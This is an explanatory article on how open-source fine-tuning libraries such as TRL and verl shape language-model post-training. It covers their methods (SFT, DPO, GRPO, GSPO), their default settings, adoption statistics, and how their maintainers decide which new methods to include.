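# Open-Source Fine-Tuning Libraries as De Facto Standards for Aligning Language Models

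## What a fine-tuning library does

A fine-tuning library is shared code for further training an existing language model. A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company or laboratory first trains the model on a very large body of raw text, which is expensive. All later training is called post-training. It turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and writes in a certain manner. Developers also do much of the work of alignment during post-training, trying to make the model behave as people intend.

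Anyone can download an open model's weights and, with a suitable graphics processor (GPU), post-train the model. Most people who do this install a library instead of writing the training code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), from the company Hugging Face, as one of the most widely used. Two others, verl and OpenRLHF, are designed for training across many machines. Such libraries can set de facto standards through wide use, although no standards body has adopted any of these three. People who adopt a library also take on its methods, settings, shortcuts and bugs.

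### One run, from data file to trained model

Here is a complete training program in TRL:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import SFTTrainer

conversations = load_dataset("trl-lib/Capybara", split="train")
run = SFTTrainer(model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B", train_dataset=conversations)
run.train()
```

The user has chosen a model (Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) and a dataset (Capybara, a collection of conversations). The library's code does the rest, and the user doesn't need to have read it. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents the steps.

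In the training data, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a role, such as user or assistant, and some text. The model's input must be a single sequence, so the trainer applies a chat template, which joins the messages and adds markers for who is speaking and where each turn ends. If the template ends a turn with one marker and the settings name a different one as the end of the text, the trained model may not stop where it should.

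Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. In an example from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the text " blue." becomes 6303 and 13. The trainer shortens any sequence above a maximum length and pads short ones with filler so that several fit into one batch. It also masks some positions, including all padding, so that they do not count when it measures the model's errors. Whether the user's messages count depends on the format of the data file. If the file separates each prompt from its completion, only the completion counts. If it stores each conversation as a single list of messages, every token in the conversation counts and the model also learns to imitate the user, unless a setting restricts training to the assistant's messages.

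The model then reads the batch. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the trainer compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The result is the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 1%.

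The software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the step is the gradient times a fixed number called the learning rate. AdamW, TRL's default optimizer, also adjusts each step using a running record of earlier gradients. The software repeats this process for each batch. The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights on disk, from which the user can resume the run or load the model.

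The script uses a configuration with 133 settings but specifies none of them. Many affect only logging and storage, but others, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the maximum length, directly affect the resulting weights. TRL's shortest script for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also requires the user to choose a function that scores answers. The GRPO configuration has 178 settings.

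### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The run above is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce written examples. It is the simplest form of post-training and usually the first. Its weakness, as Liu and colleagues explain, is that good examples are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

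A reward model puts such comparisons to use. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score $r$, and train it so that the scores predict the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference in score:

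$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 73% with a one-point lead. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning on its own.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$, and each answer that it generates for scoring is a rollout. Maximizing the score alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like and the policy can drift towards answers that it overrates. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that usually comes from the supervised stage:

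$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, or roughly how much more probable those answers have become since training began. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the reference model, and setting $\beta = 0$ removes the penalty.

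Early large systems mostly pursued this objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. A further model, the critic, estimates what score to expect, and the advantage is the actual result minus the expected one. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. To keep each update small, it stops rewarding a change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, count four models that have to run together: policy, critic, reward model and reference model. When they profiled PPO on a model with 7 billion weights, generating the answers took 80% of the training time. They also list eleven implementation tricks that OpenRLHF uses to keep PPO stable, such as starting the critic from the reward model's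 weights and freezing the policy for the first part of training. Most of these are not in the objective above, so a library's version of PPO includes much more than the formula.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with most of this machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

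$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

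DPO training looks much like supervised fine-tuning. It uses a file of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, and needs no rollouts. However, it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption being roughly right, and its loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. In practice, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the margin typically widens because the rejected answer becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely.

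Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) brings the rollouts back but leaves out the critic. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

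Suppose that two of four answers are correct, and that correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The other common definition of the standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, gives ±0.87, so the programmer has to choose between them. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no signal from that prompt. Because GRPO relies entirely on comparing answers within a group, it often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The rewards often come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, in which case no one has to train a reward model.

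### The layers of software

None of these libraries does the whole job alone. A typical reinforcement learning run passes through several layers of code, which different teams maintain.

| Layer | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical computing | PyTorch | Carries out the arithmetic on GPUs and computes gradients |
| Distribution | DeepSpeed | Splits weights, gradients and optimizer records across many GPUs |
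| Model definitions | Transformers | Provides the code for each type of model, and a general-purpose trainer |
| Rollout engine | vLLM | Generates the policy's answers at high speed |
| Fine-tuning library | TRL, verl | Combines the layers below into ready-made SFT, PPO or GRPO training |
| Tools built on top | Unsloth, Axolotl | Add speed or convenience to a fine-tuning library's trainers |

The rollout engine is separate from the rest of the system for speed, since generation takes up so much of the total time. This means two programs compute the policy's probabilities, and their results differ slightly.

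A fine-tuning library inherits default settings from the libraries it is built on. TRL's supervised trainer is a wrapper around the general trainer in Transformers. Of its 133 settings, 21 are specific to TRL and 112 come from Transformers. TRL's maintainers have changed the defaults of only four of those 112, so someone who runs the script above relies mostly on values that the Transformers developers chose for training in general.

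Unsloth and Axolotl build on TRL's code, so many of their users are also TRL users without having chosen it. *TRL v1.0* (Hugging Face, 2026), the announcement of the library's first stable version, describes what happened when a TRL release renamed an argument or changed a default. The change went straight into the projects built on TRL and became "someone else's incident". Hugging Face says it never decided to turn its research code into infrastructure and noticed only after other people had done so.

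### Interfaces, menus and defaults

A library can standardize its interfaces, its menu of methods or its default values, and these do not always spread together.

Interfaces are the names and formats that other software has to match. TRL's DPO trainer, for example, takes data with fields called "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". Datasets in any other form need conversion, which gives people who publish datasets a reason to use those names. An interface mostly affects how much work something takes and does not by itself determine what a model learns.

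A fine-tuning library gives users a set of methods they can run without programming them. TRL offers more than 75, and its DPO trainer alone accepts fifteen variants of the loss. A researcher can implement a missing method, but that may take days, while using a listed one takes one line. Libraries also copy code from each other. According to PyTorch's documentation, the DPO loss in torchtune, a separate fine-tuning library, is based on TRL's code, so people who have never installed TRL may be training with code derived from it.

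Defaults are the values that apply when the user doesn't specify any, as in the script above. They are the easiest of the three to overlook because they don't appear in the user's own code. They can also differ between libraries that share an interface. EasyDeL is another training library, and its *grpo config* has many of the same setting names as TRL's GRPO configuration, including `beta`, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. The default for `beta` is 0.04 in EasyDeL but zero in TRL, and Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also gives zero. Two people can therefore run GRPO on the same model and data, leave `beta` alone, and train towards different objectives, because only EasyDeL's default penalizes drifting from the reference model.

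## How many projects depend on the same few libraries

Nobody keeps a register of who uses which fine-tuning library, so people usually estimate use from counts of downloads, bookmarks and published models. All of these counts show a small group of libraries in the lead, but the top-ranked library differs from one count to another.

When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 on 31 March 2026, it compared the library with eight other systems on measures including monthly downloads from PyPI, the public archive from which most Python programmers install packages, and stars on GitHub, where these projects keep their code. A star is a bookmark that any registered user can add with one click. The table below shows the six systems with the most downloads. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of how new methods get into training libraries, provides the October star counts.

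| Library | PyPI downloads a month, March 2026 | GitHub stars, March 2026 | GitHub stars, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3,000,000 | 17,800 | 19,551 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 5,818 |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | not listed |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | 23,926 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 75,583 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 10,097 |

TRL has more than three quarters of the downloads in Hugging Face's comparison but only about a seventh of the stars. LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL but less than 1% as many downloads.

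Hugging Face makes TRL and chose which libraries to compare it with. Anyone can check the download and star counts, so the main risk of bias is in that choice. Hugging Face left out Unsloth and Axolotl because they build on TRL, though Unsloth had 78,250 stars in October, more than any library in the table.

TRL still leads in later download figures. Awesome Python's *fine tuning*, a directory page, lists what appear to be monthly downloads of about 2.2 million for TRL, 750,000 for Unsloth and 12,000 for Axolotl. Its star counts are slightly higher than Pan's, so it probably dates from late October 2026 or later. If so, TRL's downloads had fallen by a quarter since March. People may have been leaving TRL, but a few large automated systems could also cause a change of that size.

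### What downloads and stars measure

PyPI counts file transfers, so its totals don't show how many people use a library. Many software teams run automated tests whenever someone edits their code, and each run may install every package again on a clean machine. One busy team can therefore add thousands of downloads a month without training a model. Some organizations also keep a mirror, a complete copy of PyPI, which downloads each new version of every package. PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download counts, filters out the mirrors it knows about. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard installer, but that count still includes automated tests, which also use pip.

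Other installations do not appear in PyPI's count. OpenRLHF provides instructions for installing directly from its GitHub repository, which bypasses PyPI's copy. According to Anaconda's *trl*, users had downloaded TRL about 54,400 times in total through Conda, another package system, far fewer than through PyPI. Containers, which are packaged copies of a whole software setup, matter more because a company can install a library in one container and run that container on a thousand machines, while PyPI records only one download.

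These errors probably inflate TRL's lead over verl and OpenRLHF. TRL runs on a single GPU with standard software, so it is easy to use in automated tests, tutorials and other packages. The other two are mostly for clusters, where one engineer may install the software for a whole team. Download counts also treat a student's afternoon experiment the same as a month of training on hundreds of GPUs.

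Stars have different problems. A star shows that someone noticed a library and perhaps meant to try it. Giving one takes little effort, and people rarely remove it when they stop using the project. Stars also favor projects with a broad audience, such as LLaMA-Factory, which has a visual interface for people who don't want to write code.

TRL's maintainers have started to collect data that comes much closer to a count of training runs. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, TRL sends a short anonymous message each time a program creates a trainer. The message includes the trainer's name, the type of model and a rough number of GPUs. TRL doesn't send it from automated tests that identify themselves as such, and users can turn it off. Hugging Face says it collects the data because the maintainers otherwise can't know which parts of the library matter to users.

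### Models and papers

Published models are better evidence of actual training. When TRL 1.0 was released, a maintainer who posts as qgallouedec wrote that more than 130,000 public models on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models and datasets, had been trained with it. Hugging Face's *Models* listed about 3 million models in June 2026, which would put TRL's share at a little over 4%. But that total includes image generators, speech models, base models and converted copies of other people's work, so TRL's share of post-trained language models must be higher, though nobody seems to have calculated it.

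Counting models by library is also difficult. A model on the Hugging Face Hub can have several tags. For instance, *facanogo/model* is tagged with both "unsloth" and "trl", so adding the totals for those tags would count it twice. The totals would also miss the many models that companies keep private.

No one seems to have counted how many research papers depend on each library, so there are only examples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) ran every reinforcement learning experiment in verl. It used what it describes as verl's default hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty, but set some other values itself, such as the number of answers per prompt. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) used three systems: a commercial service from Together AI for supervised fine-tuning, TRL for DPO, and verl for reinforcement learning. One of the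 methods it compared used verl's GRPO code without modification. A researcher may well depend on several libraries, each for the methods it handles best, and a count that assigned one library to each paper would miss this.

### Projects built on other projects

Many of the libraries counted separately above share training code. In Hugging Face's comparison, LLaMA-Factory relies on TRL for PPO and for preference training (DPO and two related methods). Pan found that ms-swift, another general fine-tuning library, builds its reinforcement learning trainers on TRL, as Unsloth does. Open-r1, a public attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, trains with TRL directly. ART, a library for training agents, relies on both Unsloth and TRL.

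Eight of the repositories in Pan's list had more than 10,000 stars in October 2026. TRL is one of them, and five others (Unsloth, LLaMA-Factory, open-r1, ms-swift and ART) use its code for at least some methods. The other two, verl and OpenRLHF, are independent of it. Axolotl, which the list omits, also uses TRL's code. TRL's star count therefore understates how many people run its code.

Other projects also run on verl, including rLLM, another tool for training agents, and RAGEN, which adds support for tasks with many steps. *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) compared ten libraries and found that several took their training code from TRL and many others used verl's.

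When a default changes in TRL, Unsloth's users get the new value with their next upgrade unless their own scripts set it. Unsloth's developers can prevent this by setting the value themselves or by holding TRL at an older version, but both take work, and they have to notice the change first. Because people install and upgrade at different times, two Unsloth users can train with different settings for a while.

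It is unclear how many projects are exposed in this way. ecosyste.ms' *trl*, a page in an index of open-source packages, lists 47 packages that depend on TRL, but the page is out of date and still gives a pre-1.0 version as the latest. Such an index can only include public packages, and Hugging Face says that most deployments of TRL are private, so the true number is certainly larger.

Fine-tuning libraries also depend on some of the same software. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveyed sixteen libraries for reinforcement learning in which generation and training run at the same time. They come from many organizations, including ByteDance, NVIDIA, Alibaba, Meta and Google. Eight use Ray, a program that coordinates work across machines. A fault in Ray could affect all eight, even though their training code differs.

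### Where the influence ends

Most of the largest models are trained with other software. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026, and noted the training system named in each.

| Training system named in the report | Models |
|---|---|
| In-house system | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, gpt-oss, MiniMax-M2, LongCat-Flash-Thinking and its 2601 version |
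| AReaL | Ring-1T, Ling and Ring 2.6 |
| slime | GLM-4.5 |
| NeMo-RL | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| NeMo-Aligner, the predecessor of NeMo-RL | Llama-Nemotron |
| Not stated | MiniMax-M1 |

Four of the 13 reports name one of the seven libraries that Pan tracked, but none names TRL, verl or OpenRLHF, which are among those seven.

Even those four are weak evidence that large developers adopt shared libraries, because in each case a company used its own software, which it had also made public. Z.ai, which trained GLM-4.5, created slime with Tsinghua University. Ant Group, which trained the Ring and Ling models, develops AReaL, and NVIDIA develops both NeMo-RL and the Nemotron models. Outsiders who install slime or AReaL get code close to what trained a very large model, but that model's developers did not inherit anyone else's defaults.

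Large developers have practical reasons to write their own systems. TRL has no built-in support for tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer's computation across several GPUs and helps with models too large for one GPU. Training agents adds further demands. MiniMax trained MiniMax-M2.5 with its own system, Forge, which according to Hugging Face handled millions of samples a day and more than a hundred thousand different agent setups and environments. A company at this scale employs engineers who can write a training loop, and a general library may hinder them.

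The 13 reports are a partial survey. Pan included only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract, which excludes Qwen3 and at least five other large open models. Closed models are also missing. The reports contain only what developers chose to disclose, and an in-house system may include code copied from a public library. Still, TRL's 3 million downloads don't show that it shapes the best-known models. Its direct influence is on the much larger number of smaller models that companies, researchers and hobbyists adapt for themselves, and on the experiments in which researchers test new methods.

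### Why users converge

Projects rely on the same few libraries partly because popularity makes a library a better choice. Griggs and Moritz advise readers that, among libraries with the features they need, the more widely adopted ones are often preferable. More people have tested them in more situations, and help is easier to find. Teaching has a similar effect because students tend to keep using the tools they learned first. A Carnegie Mellon University course, for instance, used OpenRLHF as its example in spring 2025.

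Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur modeled it in a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Imagine two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of user, who arrive one at a time in random order. One kind naturally prefers A and the other B, but both also value whatever earlier users have chosen. For a user who prefers A, the two options are worth

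$$\text{A: } a + r\,n_A \qquad\qquad \text{B: } b + r\,n_B \qquad\qquad (a > b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the values of the technologies in themselves, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already adopted each, and $r$ is the benefit from each earlier adopter. This user picks B anyway once

$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a - b}{r}$$

If the natural preference for A is worth as much as 1,000 earlier adopters, B needs a lead of more than 1,000 before users who prefer A will choose it. A similar threshold applies on the other side. The lead drifts up and down at random as users arrive, and Arthur showed that it is certain to cross one of the thresholds eventually, after which everybody chooses the same technology. Chance events early on can therefore decide which technology wins, even if it isn't the better one.

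Paul David had given the best-known example four years earlier, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when it helped keep a typewriter's moving parts from jamming. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought machines that typists could already use, even after jamming was no longer a problem. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the newer Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

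Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments and suspected that August Dvorak, who had designed and patented the rival keyboard, had been involved in them. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. More generally, they argued that the survival of an early standard doesn't prove that a mistake was made. Showing harmful lock-in requires evidence that a better alternative was available, that switching would have been worthwhile, and that people still failed to switch. They argued that well-documented cases are rare.

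Fine-tuning libraries' recent history only partly fits Arthur's model. TRL was first released in January 2023, nearly two years before verl (November 2024), and in September 2025 it still led with 15,300 stars to verl's 12,900. By March 2026 verl had overtaken it. Slime, first released in June 2025, went from 1,500 stars to 8,686 in just over a year. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), an April survey, listed DeepSpeed-Chat and Colossal-AI among the major libraries, but neither appears in Hugging Face's comparison a year later or in Pan's list of October 2026. The lists' different scopes may partly explain this, but users were clearly not stuck with the first library to become popular.

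Arthur's model assumes that the technologies stay the same and that nobody switches after choosing one. But post-training methods moved from PPO to DPO to GRPO within a few years, and each change gave new libraries a chance to attract users. Users also have very different needs. In the model's terms, someone who has to train across hundreds of GPUs has such a strong natural preference for verl that TRL's popularity hardly matters, so the two can coexist for a long time. Switching is also fairly easy, because competing libraries mostly read the same model files. OpenRLHF, for example, loads and saves models in Hugging Face's format. That format looks much harder to displace than any one library.

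Downloads have shifted more slowly than GitHub stars. When verl had more stars than TRL, TRL still had about thirty times as many downloads. Torchtune had 370,900 downloads a month although its last release was eleven months old. Some of these downloads come from scripts that nobody has looked at for a long time. Many newer tools run on TRL, so a user who switches to a competitor may still be running TRL's code.

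Liebowitz and Margolis would want evidence that users are locked in to an inferior library, and none of this provides it. Their skepticism about lock-in is less reassuring when applied to individual settings within a library. People abandon a worse product when they can tell it is worse, and a user can see within a day that one library is slower than another. But to find out that a default has made a model slightly worse, someone has to train the model twice and have a test sensitive enough to detect the difference. Most users have no reason to do that.

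## How maintainers decide which methods to include

Most users choose among the methods their library already includes, so maintainers have a lot of influence over how others train models. Maintainers have far more methods to choose from than they could add. In each month of the first half of 2026, researchers published at least 144 papers that proposed a new way to train language models with reinforcement learning. Pan, a student at the University of Melbourne, traced how many such methods reach the libraries.

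### How many methods get in

Pan began with about 139,000 papers on AI, machine learning and language from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentions both language models and reinforcement learning. Of these, 1,598 propose a general method. A paper counts if its main contribution is a new or modified part of the training process and its authors present it as useful for language models in general. Papers that apply an existing algorithm to a new field don't count, nor do variants of DPO, which have a separate category. A manual check of 200 papers agreed with this classification in 188 cases.

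Pan then wrote a program to look for these methods in seven libraries: TRL, verl, OpenRLHF, slime, AReaL, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL and Alibaba's ROLL. It reads each library's code after every change to the main branch and lists the available algorithms and settings. This is harder because libraries often use different names for the same thing. For example, the setting for clip-higher, which raises the upper end of PPO's band for probability ratios, is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. A separate search of the code for citations of the methods' papers found nine methods that the program had missed.

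By October 2026, 37 of the 1,598 methods (2.3%) had reached at least one library, and seven were in three or more. These counts include experimental features and example scripts as well as options in the main training code. They are minimums because the search finds only settings that the program recognizes and code that cites its source. Adding four more libraries would raise the rate only to 2.4%.

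The share of new methods that get into a library has been falling. To treat older and newer papers equally, Pan grouped them by quarter and checked which methods got in within 180 days. Over five quarters, the number of new methods rose from 72 to 386 a quarter, but the number that got in stayed between five and seven, so the share dropped from 6.9% to 1.3%. Maintainers did speed up somewhat, as three methods reached their first library in the first quarter of 2025 and ten did in the last. But part of that increase is because the pool contains no papers from before 2025, so there were few methods to add at the start.

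When maintainers add a method, they usually do so quickly. The median time from paper to main branch is 30 days. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reached TRL three days after the paper appeared in July 2025. Verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime added it within a week, and all seven libraries now include it. Researchers proposed 43 other general methods that month, and only two of them reached any of the seven libraries.

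GSPO changes one quantity in GRPO. By the time the policy learns from an answer, its weights may have changed since it wrote that answer. GRPO corrects for this by comparing the new and old probability of each token separately, while GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, so $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer has become three times as likely and the rest haven't changed, that token's ratio is 3 in GRPO, but the whole answer's ratio in GSPO is only about 1.01.

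TRL users switch to GSPO by setting `importance_sampling_level` to "sequence". The GSPO configuration in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of settings for reproducing published methods, also sets the KL penalty to zero. The page cites a comment on a verl pull request for that choice, so even the details of a method can pass from one library to another.

### What the included methods have in common

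To see how included methods differ from the rest, Pan compared 31 papers from 2025 whose methods a library had added with a random sample of 150 papers from the same quarters whose methods no library had added.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a policy with at least 30 billion weights | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clipping limit, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
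| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Responded to a training failure that someone had observed | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

The two groups differ in model size, but not in whether the code was published. The common advice to publish code may still be good for researchers who want others to use their method. Maintainers may find results on large models more convincing. Large runs may also break in ways that small ones don't, leading the people who do them to come up with fixes that others need. Most of the methods in three or more libraries address problems of long or large runs, such as instability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

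Companies such as ByteDance and NVIDIA both maintain libraries and publish methods, so maintainers may also favor their own company's work. Eleven of the 37 included papers came from a company that maintains one of the seven libraries, and six of those methods are in that company's own library. However, the gap in model size remains when papers from these companies are left out. Of the 19 included papers in that comparison, 6 trained a large policy, compared with 9 of 119 others. The numbers are small and the comparison is observational. Large models, industry authors and well-known teams also tend to occur together, so the data can't show that testing a method on a bigger model would get it into a library.

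One plausible reason maintainers prefer small changes to the loss is that they can offer such a change as one or two settings in an existing trainer, while a method with an extra model or training stage may need its own trainer. But the amount of code explains less of this preference than one might expect. Pull requests that changed a coefficient or clipping limit had a median of 88 lines, about the same as the 80 for methods that add a new term to the loss.

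For 18 of the 37 papers, someone other than the authors implemented the method in at least one library.

### Silence is more common than refusal

The public record shows few cases in which maintainers considered one of the other 1,561 methods and turned it down. Pan downloaded all 26,960 issues, pull requests and discussions from the seven libraries' GitHub pages and searched them for every method. (An issue is a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature.) For 1,500 of the 1,561 methods, or 96%, no thread contained the paper's link, identifier or full title. Searching for distinctive method names as well lowered this share only to 95%. Maintainers declined 8 methods and redirected 4 others, for instance to a separate repository.

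For 40 of the methods, someone had opened a pull request or asked for an implementation. Of the 28 pull requests, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had received no reply from anyone who had ever merged a pull request in that library. The 20 requests for an implementation did no better, and scheduled cleanups of inactive threads closed eight of them. CFPO's reception was fairly typical. Pull requests for it in OpenRLHF and verl got no reply from a maintainer, and TRL's maintainers declined it over tests and documentation.

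Merged pull requests drew criticism more often than unmerged ones. Of the 88 merged pull requests that added recent methods, 60 had drawn at least one concern, mostly about the design or missing tests, and maintainers merged 41 with a concern still unresolved. Contributors showed training results about equally often whether or not their work was merged. The clearest difference was whether anyone else replied. Half of the unmerged pull requests got no reply from anyone except the person who opened them, compared with 17 of the 88 merged ones.

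Maintainers may have made decisions about some of the papers that have no public discussion. They can discuss a paper in a private chat, or read it and find it unconvincing, without leaving a public record. Coding the threads also involves judgment, and one reader did most of the final coding of the reviews.

Older research on open-source projects, which Pan reviews, is consistent with this. Georgios Gousios and colleagues found in 2014 that decisions on pull requests depend on a small number of factors and that few rejections are for technical reasons. In a follow-up the next year, the people who merge contributions said they had trouble keeping quality high and deciding which contributions to look at first. Jason Tsay and colleagues, also in 2014, found that project managers consider their social ties to a contributor as well as technical merit. A good method from someone the maintainers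 don't know can therefore wait a long time even if nobody objects to it.

### Each library has its own rules

What happens to a proposed method depends heavily on where someone proposes it. The table below shows how the seven libraries handled methods from 2025 or later. Pan counted anyone who had already merged a pull request in a library as one of its maintainers, which is an approximation.

| Library | Methods added | Pull requests for them opened by maintainers | Other proposals | Still open | Declined or redirected | Lapsed |
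|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 30 | 1 of 27 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| TRL | 24 | 13 of 23 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| AReaL | 14 | 3 of 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeMo-RL | 14 | 2 of 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ROLL | 12 | no pull requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slime | 11 | 6 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenRLHF | 9 | 4 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

TRL's maintainers made ten of the twelve refusals and redirections. They usually give reasons, most commonly that too few people want the method and that it would be a burden to maintain. Before adding an option to one of the main trainers, they want to see demand, and they have also asked contributors to reproduce a paper's results.

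The maintainers can be strict about the main trainers because TRL also has an experimental section with much lower requirements. In the stable section, changes that break users' programs have to wait for a new major version. In the experimental section, according to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, anything can change or disappear in any release, and the maintainers may not fix bugs. A new method should start outside TRL and move into the experimental section once it is ready for early users. After that it needs tests, documentation and an example. Maintainers promote it to the stable section when its interface has settled and people clearly want it.

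Hugging Face says the deciding factor is how much work a method takes to maintain relative to how much it is used. A method can therefore qualify by being popular or by being easy to maintain. KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, was one of the candidates for promotion from experimental status in March 2026. To reduce the maintenance work, TRL's maintainers made KTO's code as similar as possible to the DPO trainer's, so that they could apply the same fix to both. qgallouedec reported twelve more pull requests of this kind in version 1.3 and wrote that promotion was within reach. By August, TRL's documentation no longer marked KTO as experimental.

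The arrangement is a compromise between two risks. Hugging Face thinks TRL would become irrelevant within months if it left out immature methods. But putting them all in the stable section would break other people's projects whenever an algorithm didn't work as expected.

Users of TRL's experimental section can lose methods they rely on. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Experimental Features* gave instructions for GFPO, a method that generates a group of answers and trains only on those that pass a filter, to keep reasoning short. TRL's maintainers have since removed GFPO and two other experimental trainers, including one for PAPO, a method for models that reason about images. The researchers who invented PAPO had written their code for verl, and a user rewrote it for TRL. A maintainer then asked the user to put it in the experimental section. Anyone whose scripts use the GFPO or PAPO trainer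 now has to keep an old version of TRL or copy the code. Such removals are rare across the seven libraries, whose maintainers later removed only 4 of 114 additions.

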